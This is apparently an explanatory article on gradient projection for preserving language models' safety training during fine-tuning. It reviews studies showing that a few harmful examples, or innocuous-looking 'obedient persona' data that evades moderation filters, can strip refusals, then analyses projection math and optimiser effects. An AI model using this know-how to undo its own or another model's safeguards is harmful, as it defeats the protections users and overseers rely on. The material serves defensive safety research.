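# Gradient projection for preserving safety training when language models are fine-tuned

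## How fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training

Gradient projection is a family of techniques for training a language model on new material without weakening its existing safety behaviour, especially its refusals of harmful requests. At each training step, the method works out which change to the model would best fit the new material and which would best preserve safety, then removes the part of the first that works against the second. The idea comes from older research on networks that learn several tasks. It has recently been applied to safety because researchers have documented since 2023 that safety training is easy to undo and that people often do so by accident.

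### Safety training and fine-tuning

A large language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model gives high probability to the word that comes next across an enormous collection of writing. Some of that writing is harmful, and the model learns it too. In safety training, which follows, developers usually train the model on example conversations, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and then on human judgements about which answers are better. The resulting model still holds much of the harmful knowledge but refuses most requests for it.

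Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's support conversations or a few thousand solved mathematics problems. It adjusts the same weights as the earlier stages of training, and nothing in the ordinary procedure protects what the model learned in those stages.

Many customers fine-tune models through a service that does the computing. *Antibody* (2026) assumes that the provider safety-trains a model, fine-tunes it on a dataset the customer submits, and returns the result. The customer may include harmful examples on purpose or by accident. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that gives customers more control. They write their own training loop and choose their own objective, while the service computes the gradients and updates the weights. OpenAI, whose service was used in the early experiments, closed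 self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice reproduced in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

Any defence that acts during training depends on who controls that training. A provider that runs the whole procedure can apply gradient projection to every customer's fine-tuning. If customers write their own training loop, or download the weights and train the model themselves, projection protects only those who choose to use it.

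### Two ways to lose safety

The more obvious way is to mix harmful examples into the fine-tuning data. The share of harmful examples in the data is called the harmful ratio. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to label the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 training examples. When 50 of these were harmful, a ratio of 5%, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful test requests. At a ratio of 10%, it gave unsafe answers to 51.0%, and higher ratios barely increased this. Accuracy on the film reviews stayed at about 94% throughout, so a customer who checked only the task would not have noticed the change in safety.

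A few harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The share of test requests for which the model's response received the most harmful rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Less obviously, fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They trained for five epochs (passes over the data) in batches of 20, for a total of 25 weight updates. The share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

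That figure comes from a harsh setting. The same run cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and many practitioners would discard such a model. When Qi and colleagues trained the older Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch with Meta's recommended settings, the rate of most-harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Larger update steps and smaller batches generally raised it further. The training method also matters. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and is explained below, Guo and colleagues found 2.4% unsafe answers after 100 Alpaca examples, lower than at the start, but 44.8% after 5,000. The same 5,000-example training raised the rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

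Fine-tuning on harmless data can even make a model give fewer harmful answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen-3-4B on school mathematics problems cut its rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5%. Harmless data therefore does affect safety, but erratically, and a defence that works on one model and dataset may have been tested where fine-tuning would have done little damage anyway.

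Filtering the training data may help considerably when the examples are explicitly harmful, but it can't help with Alpaca, which contains nothing to filter out. Filtering can also miss data that falls between these two cases. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations that had no toxic content but trained the model to take on an absolutely obedient persona. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the conversations, yet after ten epochs GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of most-harmful answers had risen from zero to 87.3%. These limits of filtering are the main reason to use methods that act on the update instead of the data.

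### How researchers score harmfulness

To measure safety, researchers give the model a list of harmful requests and have another model judge the answers. Papers often call the result a harmful score, but the term refers to more than one scale. In the Llama-2 experiment just described, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. They reported both the average rating, which rose from 1.05 to 1.79, and the share of answers rated 5, which rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

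| Study | Harmful requests | Judge | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 330, in 11 categories that company policies prohibit | GPT-4 | Average rating from 1 to 5, and the percentage rated 5 |
| Yi and colleagues | 1,000 from the BeaverTails collection | Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta | Percentage flagged as unsafe |
| Guo and colleagues | HEx-PHI, the benchmark that came out of the 2023 study | GPT-4o mini | Percentage judged unsafe ("attack success rate") |
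| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 1,840 from four benchmarks | Llama Guard 3, and a second model that detects compliance | Percentage unsafe, and percentage that comply |

Figures from different rows can't be compared. Even within a single study, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics problems and found it safer than the original on one set of requests (SORRY-Bench) and less safe on another (a subset of BeaverTails). The two judges also gave different results. Models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because an answer can engage with a dangerous question and still be safe.

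The paper also found that safety scores can count incoherent answers as harmful. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B's harmful rate apparently rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But models trained this way had begun to answer everything with a single letter, including harmful requests, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe, even though a lone "B" in reply to a request for a weapon is hardly dangerous. Few safety scores in this field come with a measure of whether the answers are coherent text, and the paper recommends reporting one.

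### Losses, gradients and the first-order formula

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. In fine-tuning, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the desired answer, averaged over the examples. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks.

The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate $\eta$ (eta) scales each step and is a small number, such as the 0.00001 that Yi and colleagues used. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, one plain training step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient on the current batch of examples.

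The task gradient $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the data that someone wants the model to learn. The safety gradient $g_s$ is the gradient of a safety loss $L_s$, computed on safety examples, which are trusted prompts, usually harmful requests, paired with the safe responses that the model should keep giving. People care about the percentage of unsafe answers, but that percentage comes from a judge's verdicts and has no usable gradient. The safety loss instead uses the probability of a refusal, which does have one. This loss can rise even when the percentage of unsafe answers doesn't, because a model may give a lower probability to one particular refusal and still refuse in other words.

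Two gradients can be compared using their inner product, written $\langle g_s, g_t \rangle$, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is positive when the gradients point broadly the same way, negative when they point broadly opposite ways, and zero when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between them.

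Now suppose the model takes one step on the task. What happens to the safety loss? For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, calculus gives $L_s(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_s(\theta) + \langle g_s, \Delta \rangle$. A plain training step has $\Delta = -\eta g_t$, and substituting that gives

$$L_s(\theta - \eta g_t) - L_s(\theta) \approx -\eta \langle g_s, g_t \rangle.$$

All gradient projection methods are based on this formula. Learning the task also lowers the safety loss if the inner product is positive, but raises it if the inner product is negative. In the negative case, researchers say that the gradients conflict.

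Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_t = (3, 1)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$. The inner product is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = -1$, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the safety loss by about 0.1. This damage depends on the inner product, so it can be large even when the cosine similarity is close to zero. The cosine here is about −0.14, and if both gradients were ten times as long, it would stay the same while the damage would be a hundred times as great.

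The formula is a first-order approximation, which means it treats the safety loss as having a constant slope around the current weights and ignores its curvature. The error is tiny for one small step but may not stay tiny over thousands of steps. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that second-order effects can make a model unsafe even when its first steps do not.

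### LoRA and AdamW

Few people fine-tune with the plain step just described, and two common departures from it bear on what projection can promise.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, it learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. The dimension they share, called the rank, is small, so a few directions account for the whole change to $W$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million entries, LoRA with rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Task and safety gradients under LoRA have entries only for $A$ and $B$, so they can be compared only in this much smaller space.

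Qi and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both used AdamW as their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. (It also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.) This rescaling changes the direction of the step. On the first step it leaves little but the signs of the gradient, so $(3, 1)$ in the example above becomes $(1, 1)$, whose inner product with the safety gradient $(-1, 2)$ is +1. The AdamW step therefore lowers the safety loss, whereas a step along the raw gradient would have raised it. With other numbers, AdamW can raise the safety loss when the raw gradient would have lowered it. A method that checks raw gradients and then passes them to AdamW is therefore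 checking a different step from the one the model takes.

### Forgetting, and three responses to it

Neural networks that learn a new task often lose much of their skill at an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues suggest this and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless as possible reasons why harmless data weakens refusals. The model may not completely forget what to refuse, though. After the 100-example Alpaca run, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring unsafe answers back down to zero, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn what to refuse from scratch.

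Researchers have three broad responses to forgetting, each with a version for safety. The first, replay, mixes old data in with the new. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, its rate of most-harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. With 100 safety examples mixed in, the rate still rose, but only to 23.0%. The second approach penalises change by adding a term to the loss that grows as the weights move away from a reference point in any direction. The third restricts the direction of updates. Gradient projection is of this kind, and it allows the weights to move a long way, provided that the step has no component that would raise the safety loss.

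## What it means for a task gradient to conflict with safety

A task gradient conflicts with a safety gradient when their inner product, and so their cosine similarity, is negative. A small enough plain gradient step on this task batch, from the current weights, would then raise the safety loss on the examples used to compute the safety gradient. Yi and colleagues write that a step that improves one objective will "necessarily harm the other", but this is too strong, because a longer step or a step on the next batch may not raise the safety loss. A rise in that loss also doesn't imply that the model will start answering harmful requests.

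The choice of safety loss matters more than one might expect. The usual choice is the negative log-probability of a written refusal. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities on the safety prompts have moved from those of the original model. At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so the KL loss is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is exactly zero. No data can conflict with it. After a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the loss is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$ and its gradient is $F\Delta$. Here $F$, the Fisher matrix, records how sharply the model's answers to the safety prompts change as the weights move in each direction. Suppose the first step is $\Delta = -\eta g_t$ and the next batch has the same task gradient. Then

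$$\langle g_s, g_t \rangle \approx -\eta\, g_t^\top F g_t,$$

which is never positive. With a KL loss, any task that keeps pushing the weights the same way comes into conflict with safety from the second step on, unless the push leaves the answers to safety prompts untouched. A refusal loss has no such property. The same model and data can therefore show conflict under one loss and none under the other.

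### Measurements on clean and harmful data

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients as they raised the harmful ratio. By default, they trained on the film-review task described earlier, using LoRA and batches of ten.

| Harmful ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Angle between the gradients | 88.9° | 92.9° | 95.2° | 97.5° | 99.2° |

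They conclude that clean data does not conflict with safety and that conflict grows with the share of harmful data. In a training run at a ratio of 0.25, the cosine stayed negative throughout.

The steady slope in the middle of the table follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The gradient of a mixed dataset is the weighted average of the gradients of its parts, so its inner product with the safety gradient changes linearly between the clean value and the harmful one. Only the two ends of the table are very informative, and the result at the harmful end is unsurprising because the harmful and safety examples came from the same collection, with answers in one set and refusals in the other. One might even have expected a cosine much lower than −0.16.

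The cosine is also a poor predictor of the damage to safety. The share of unsafe answers had almost levelled off by a ratio of 0.10, where linear interpolation between the first two measurements gives a cosine of about −0.01. At a ratio of 0.25, the conflict was several times stronger, but unsafe answers were hardly more common.

### Why a cosine of −0.05 can matter

In a space with $d$ dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. If LoRA trains ten million parameters, that is about 0.0003, and a cosine of −0.05 is about 160 times larger in magnitude. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect. Cosines over billions of weights were near zero whatever they compared, so they switched to comparing gradients on only the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most.

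Real gradients, though, tend to concentrate in relatively few directions. If two gradients effectively share a space of 400 dimensions, chance alone produces cosines of about 0.05. Comparing real gradients with random directions in the full parameter space therefore makes small cosines look more significant than they are.

Even small negative cosines can matter because their effects accumulate over many steps. Yi and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps (1,000 examples for ten epochs, in batches of ten). If the steps were equally long and the safety gradient kept its direction, a constant cosine of −0.05 would move the weights 50 step lengths in the direction that raises the safety loss. A thousand steps in random directions would leave the weights only about 32 step lengths from where they started, with that distance spread over all the dimensions.

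The sign of a small value is also easy to get wrong. Suppose that the inner products of single training examples with the safety gradient average −1, with a standard deviation of 10. The average over a batch of ten has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so roughly 38% of batches show no conflict even though the dataset as a whole opposes safety. With batches of 1,000 examples, fewer than one in a thousand would have the wrong sign. Noise can also produce conflict in a neutral dataset, where about half the batches will oppose safety. Yi and colleagues report a value of 0.02 on clean data but give no spread, so a large minority of steps could still conflict with safety.

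### Does harmless data conflict with safety?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give a different answer from Yi and colleagues. They compared the subspaces of safety gradients and ordinary task gradients and found them "often negatively correlated". They propose a method, intended for both harmless and harmful data, that removes the conflicting components.

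The results may differ partly because the groups compared different things. Yi and colleagues took the cosine of whole gradients, in which millions of unrelated entries dilute any opposition, and found −0.16 for harmful data. Comparing only the few leading directions shows stronger opposition. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same lead author, describes the dominant safety directions as "nearly opposite" to the gradients of harmful data.

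Harmless tasks also differ in how much they weaken safety training. *Safety at One Shot* reports the share of harmful requests that models answered after fine-tuning on each of three harmless datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this share rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 7.6% after school mathematics, 18.5% after writing database queries and 30.9% after summarising chats. Mistral and Qwen models started from higher rates, but the order of the three tasks was the same. These figures measure outcomes, not gradients, but they make it unlikely that a single cosine from film reviews holds for harmless data in general.

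The same customer dataset might conflict with one model's safety training and barely affect another's if their developers trained them on different data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that models stayed safer after fine-tuning when the original safety data had little in common with the fine-tuning data, which cut the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%.

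The safety loss and the stage of training could also each flip the sign, even with the same task and model. A well-trained model refuses almost every safety prompt at the start, so the gradient of a refusal loss is small, and much of it concerns the wording of the refusal. A KL gradient begins at zero and then tends to oppose whatever the model is learning. Yi and colleagues do not report which loss they used for their table or at which step they measured, so their 0.02 is weak evidence that harmless data does not affect safety.

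### Conflict in particular attention heads

The inner product of two gradients over the whole model is the sum of contributions from its parts, so mild agreement in most parts can hide strong conflict in a few. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the gradients in each part separately. It studies the reverse problem, in which safety training damages general ability, but it compares the same two kinds of gradient.

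Their unit was the attention head. Each layer of a language model has many heads working in parallel, and each draws on earlier words in the text in its own way. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), gives every head $h$ a score

$$C(h) = \frac{1 - \cos(g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{util}})}{2} \times \exp\left(\tilde H_{\text{gen}} - \tilde H_{\text{safe}}\right).$$

The first factor is 0 when the head's safety and general-ability gradients agree and 1 when they are opposite. The second factor depends on what changes when the researchers switch the head off. $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ ranks heads from 0 to 1 by the change in general accuracy, and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$ ranks them from 0 to 1 by the change in refusal rate. A head scores high if its gradients disagree and general ability depends on it more than refusals do.

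Cai and colleagues computed the scores from 500 general-knowledge questions and 500 harmful prompts, and sorted the heads into four equal groups. They then ran safety training on 10,000 examples separately for each group, updating only the heads in that group. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is average accuracy on four tests of general ability, and the second is the average rate of resisting harmful requests on three safety tests.

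| Model | Before | All heads | Highest-scoring quarter | Random quarter | Lowest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 / 67.2 | 36.8 / 90.6 | 56.0 / 91.8 | 57.8 / 94.4 | 61.3 / 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 / 57.3 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 / 50.1 | 26.1 / 73.0 | 19.3 / 70.2 | 30.9 / 66.1 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

The effect of fine-tuning depends on which heads are updated. On Qwen, updating the highest-scoring quarter of heads lowered general ability by 22 points, while updating the lowest-scoring quarter lowered it by less than 4 and made the model safer. The paper concludes that a small group of heads causes most of the damage. That fits the results on Qwen and Mistral, where updating a random quarter did nearly as well as updating the best one, but not those on Llama, where a random quarter did almost as badly as the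 worst.

It is less clear that gradient conflict explains the pattern. If the cosines for single heads are as small as those for whole models, say between −0.2 and 0.2, the first factor of the score ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6, while the second can vary more than sevenfold, so the ranking would mostly reflect which heads general ability depends on. Cai and colleagues tested each factor alone and report that neither predicted the damage as well as the product, but each correlation rests on four groups of heads. They also repeated the training with a projection method that removes conflict between the gradients. On Qwen, the gap between the best and worst quarters hardly narrowed (74.2% against 55.7%), so something other than the conflict that projection removes made updating those heads damaging.

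The study covers only the query weights, one of several weight matrices in each attention head, and the map stays fixed while the model changes. Its main lesson for projection is that a single yes-or-no test over all the weights can miss conflict that a test on each part would catch.

### Conflict in particular training examples

Researchers can also study which training examples weaken safety, rather than which parts of the model conflict. Bach and colleagues sorted 15,000 harmless instruction examples from the Dolly collection by the length of each example's gradient, ignoring its direction. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 2.1% of harmful requests. This rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the longest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection, and 5.8% after training on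 examples with gradients of medium length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same order, at 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%.

The examples with large gradients contained nothing harmful. They were mostly classification and short factual questions, where the training data gives a terse answer and the model would have written a paragraph. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients kept models even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points in a longer test over four successive tasks.

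The first-order formula depends on length as well as angle, so a longer gradient can do more damage at the same cosine. Bach and colleagues also compared each gradient's direction with the line from the safety-trained weights back to the pretrained ones. In parts of the last layer, long gradients pointed along that line slightly more than medium-length ones, averaging 0.119 versus 0.104 for one set of weights in Qwen and 0.104 versus 0.102 for one in Llama. They found no difference in the middle layers. So most of the effect seems to come from length.

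They argue that the choice of examples matters, not just the size of the updates, because clipping (shrinking any batch gradient that exceeds a limit) barely helped. In the four-task test, clipping reduced Qwen's average compliance rate from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting middling examples reduced it to 10.2%. But they trained with AdamW, which divides out the overall scale of the gradient. If clipping shrinks most batches by a similar factor, AdamW largely undoes the shrinking, so the comparison barely tests the effect of update size.

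### Does conflict cause the loss of safety?

The causal claim is that each conflicting step raises the safety loss a little, until the model stops refusing harmful requests. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and earlier papers extend this claim to harmless data, attributing most of the harm to a minority of unusual examples. If they are right, fine-tuning on the least conflicting examples should leave safety largely intact.

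Guo and colleagues tested this prediction. They ranked the examples in the Alpaca collection with two methods and picked the 100 that looked least dangerous under each. One method scores each example by how closely its gradient resembles that of openly harmful data, and the other is Guan and colleagues' procedure. Guo and colleagues then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each subset, and did the same with two versions of the model that they had first given extra safety training. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

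| Starting model | Before | 100 random examples | Least similar to harmful data | Lowest-ranked by Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Guo and colleagues write in one passage that all the subsets break safety "to a comparable degree", and in another that conflict affects how severe the damage is. Their results fit the second claim better. Avoiding examples that resemble harmful data cut the rise in unsafe answers by about a third for two of the models and by a seventh for the other. But more than half the answers were still unsafe, so removing the worst examples is not enough to protect a model.

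This is good evidence against the theory that a few bad examples are responsible, but much weaker evidence against gradient conflict, because nobody compared these examples with a safety gradient. An example can be far from the harmful gradient and still oppose the safety gradient, since Yi and colleagues report a cosine of only −0.16 between the two. The ranking is also relative, so the hundred least conflicting examples in Alpaca may all conflict somewhat. Examples that are neutral at the start may also not be neutral twenty steps later.

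If fine-tuning raises the safety loss, the weights must have moved in conflict with safety at some point. The total change in the safety loss over a run equals the sum, over every tiny stretch of the path, of the inner product between the safety gradient at that point and the movement of the weights. That sum can be positive only if some of the inner products are. Experiments can test whether this conflict is visible before training, in the raw gradients of particular examples. Guo and colleagues' result suggests that it mostly isn't, which is a problem for methods that select data before training but not for methods that measure conflict again at every step.

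Guo and colleagues explain the damage in terms of curvature. They estimated the Fisher matrix for refusals, block by block, before and after training on 100 harmless examples. In one weight matrix of the last layer, the largest curvature rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They then took the last layer's internal state from the safe model and inserted it into the damaged model as it began its answer, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing words over complying ones. They infer that the damaged model still detects harmful requests but that its final layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

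The insertion experiment is strong evidence about where the failure shows up. It is harder to tell from the curvature figures whether curvature caused it. Guo and colleagues estimated the curvature matrix from the gradients of written refusals, which grow when a model no longer gives refusals much probability. The damage would therefore increase measured curvature somewhat whatever its cause, although that doesn't explain why curvature fell in the middle layers. High curvature is still compatible with conflict, because where the safety loss curves sharply, its gradient changes quickly, and a task that was neutral at first can come into conflict within a few steps.

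### Learning rate, batch size and number of steps

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that the loss of safety often comes from poor training settings rather than an inherent trade-off between safety and usefulness. They fine-tuned Llama models on three harmless instruction datasets. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% with no loss of task performance. They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training, which makes the weights change more smoothly and needs no safety examples. They identified unsafe answers by searching for keywords, which is cruder than having a model judge them.

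These settings bear on the causal question because they can be changed without changing the data. To first order, safety damage and task progress over $N$ steps both grow with $\eta N$, so halving the learning rate $\eta$ and doubling the number of steps should change neither. The error from curvature within each step grows with $\eta^2$, so the same change halves the total error. If a run with a lower learning rate learns the task equally well and stays safer, the direction of the task gradient can't fully explain the damage. Kim and colleagues' result suggests this but doesn't isolate the effect, since taking fewer steps also keeps the weights closer to their starting values.

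Training settings also affect how to interpret Guo and colleagues' experiment. When Guan and colleagues varied the settings for their selected examples, harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and at batch sizes between 10 and 20, and it levelled off at a high value for learning rates above 0.00005. Guo and colleagues used 100 examples, batches of 20 and a learning rate of exactly 0.00005. They therefore compared low-conflict data with random data in conditions where almost any data does heavy damage. Conflict might matter more or less with gentler settings. For harmless data, a projection method should have to beat plain fine-tuning at well-chosen settings, since plain fine-tuning needs no safety examples or second gradient.

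## Projecting the task update against a safety gradient

When the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, one remedy is to change the task gradient just enough to end the conflict. The corrected gradient $\tilde g$ should be as close as possible to $g_t$ while having a non-negative inner product with $g_s$:

$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\|\tilde g - g_t\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle \tilde g, g_s\rangle \ge 0.$$

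If $g_t$ already meets the condition, it stays as it is. If it doesn't, the correction should run entirely along $g_s$, because any part of it at right angles to $g_s$ would make it longer without affecting the inner product. So $\tilde g = g_t + c\,g_s$ for some positive number $c$. The smallest $c$ that works brings the inner product up to exactly zero, which requires $\langle g_t, g_s\rangle + c\,\|g_s\|^2 = 0$. Solving for $c$ gives the projection rule:

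$$\tilde g = g_t - \frac{\langle g_t, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s .$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with task gradient $g_t = (-3, 4)$ and safety gradient $g_s = (2, 1)$. Their inner product is −2 and the squared length of $g_s$ is 5, so the rule subtracts −2/5 of $g_s$. This adds (0.8, 0.4) to $g_t$ and gives (−2.2, 4.4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would have raised the safety loss by about 0.2, while the projected step leaves it unchanged to first order. The task loss still falls by 2.42 instead of 2.5, which is 96.8% of the original first-order decrease.

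Projection keeps a fraction $1 - \cos^2$ of the first-order task progress, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. At −0.16, the value Yi and colleagues measured when all the training data was harmful, it keeps 97.4%. Losing so little progress is desirable when the task is harmless, but when the data is harmful, a single projected step teaches the model harmful answers almost as fast as an ordinary step. Any protection must come from preserving the refusals on the safety examples over many steps, and from those refusals generalizing to other harmful requests.

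The update $g_t + c\,g_s$ is similar to replay, in which a developer mixes safety examples into the training data. Since $c$ is positive, both methods add some of the safety gradient to the task gradient. Replay adds a fixed amount at every step, while projection adds exactly enough to cancel the first-order damage to safety, or nothing if the gradients don't conflict.

### Origins in continual learning

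*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced this constraint for networks that learn many tasks in sequence. Its method, GEM, stores some examples of every task. While the network learns a new task, GEM computes a gradient for each earlier task and finds the vector closest to the new task's gradient that conflicts with none of the earlier ones. With several constraints, this vector has no simple formula, so whenever there is a conflict GEM solves a small optimisation problem with one unknown per earlier task.

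In one test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits over 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 53%, and GEM reached 86%. With five passes over each task, which makes forgetting worse, ordinary training fell to 43% and GEM rose to 89%. GEM allows losses on earlier tasks to fall as well as stay level, and in the single-pass run, learning later tasks raised accuracy on earlier ones by 5 points on average.

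The method assumes, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state, that each loss is nearly linear over one small step and that the stored examples represent the old tasks. They also trained with plain gradient steps, so the network moved exactly along the corrected gradient. When a language model is fine-tuned, its updates usually don't follow the corrected gradient exactly.

GEM is slow because it needs a gradient for every old task at every step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaces the separate constraints with a single one. Its method, Averaged GEM (A-GEM), draws a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks, computes one gradient and applies the projection rule above. This is much faster, but the guarantee is weaker. A-GEM forbids only a rise in the average loss, so the loss on an individual old task can still rise. GEM forbids that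 too, but it may therefore block a step that would have improved the average.

Researchers usually treat safety as one old task, in which case the two methods use the same formula. That formula still averages over the safety examples, which may cover weapons, fraud and self-harm. A step can therefore leave the average refusal loss unchanged while weakening refusals about weapons and strengthening those about fraud.

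### What the optimiser can undo

AdamW's rescaling of the gradient can make the projected update conflict with the safety gradient again. Suppose it multiplies the two coordinates in the example by 1 and 0.25. The projected gradient (−2.2, 4.4) becomes (−2.2, 1.1), whose inner product with the safety gradient is −3.3. A step of 0.1 then raises the safety loss by 0.33, which is more than the original step with neither projection nor rescaling. Projection still helps, because rescaling the unprojected gradient gives (−3, 1), which raises the safety loss by 0.5.

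The obvious fix is to let the optimiser rescale the update first and then project the result. Projecting (−3, 1) gives (−1, 2), which is orthogonal to the safety gradient. To first order, the task loss falls by 1.1 whichever step comes first. The two reductions are equal whenever the scaling factors are the same and both projections take effect. In theory, then, projecting last protects safety better without slowing progress on the task.

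Experiments in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) support this. According to the paper, earlier projection methods had all used plain gradient steps. When the researchers passed projected gradients to Adam, which is AdamW without the separate shrinking of the weights, an agent learning three video games in turn forgot the earlier ones. Projecting Adam's output instead prevented the forgetting.

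In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much of the weight change leaks into protected directions. They trained a small Qwen model for 60 Adam steps on eight examples while trying to protect the directions to which each weight matrix responds most strongly, which together made up 99% of its total response. The table shows the share of the weight change that landed in these directions and how much the loss rose on unrelated sentences.

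| Where the projection acts | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| On the gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| On Adam's step | 0% | 0.13 |
| On both | 0% | 3.28 |

Projecting Adam's step worked best. But leakage can't fully explain this, because projecting both the gradient and the step also eliminated leakage, yet did more harm than projecting the gradient alone. The run was also tiny and protected a large fixed part of each matrix, whereas the single-gradient rule protects one direction that changes at every step.

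Another problem comes from Adam dividing its updates by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, point out that weakening the gradient in some direction also shrinks this average, so Adam takes larger steps there relative to the gradient. If a method halves one weight's gradient at every step, Adam divides by half as much, and the weight moves as far as before. In such a case, they measured steps 2.14 times as large relative to the gradient, against a predicted 2.

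The repair uses the corrected gradient for the direction and the original gradient for the running average of squares. In a 256-million-weight language model that learned eight subject areas in turn, this cut the forgetting score from 11.0 to 9.1, compared with 12.6 for no protection. When the areas overlapped heavily, the repair helped only if the strength of the projection adapted to the overlap. At a fixed strength, it did worse than no protection (14.1 against 13.2). The effect of projection on the running average probably matters less for the single-gradient rule, because at a cosine of −0.05 projection removes only 0.25% of the gradient's squared length.

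### A result that points the other way

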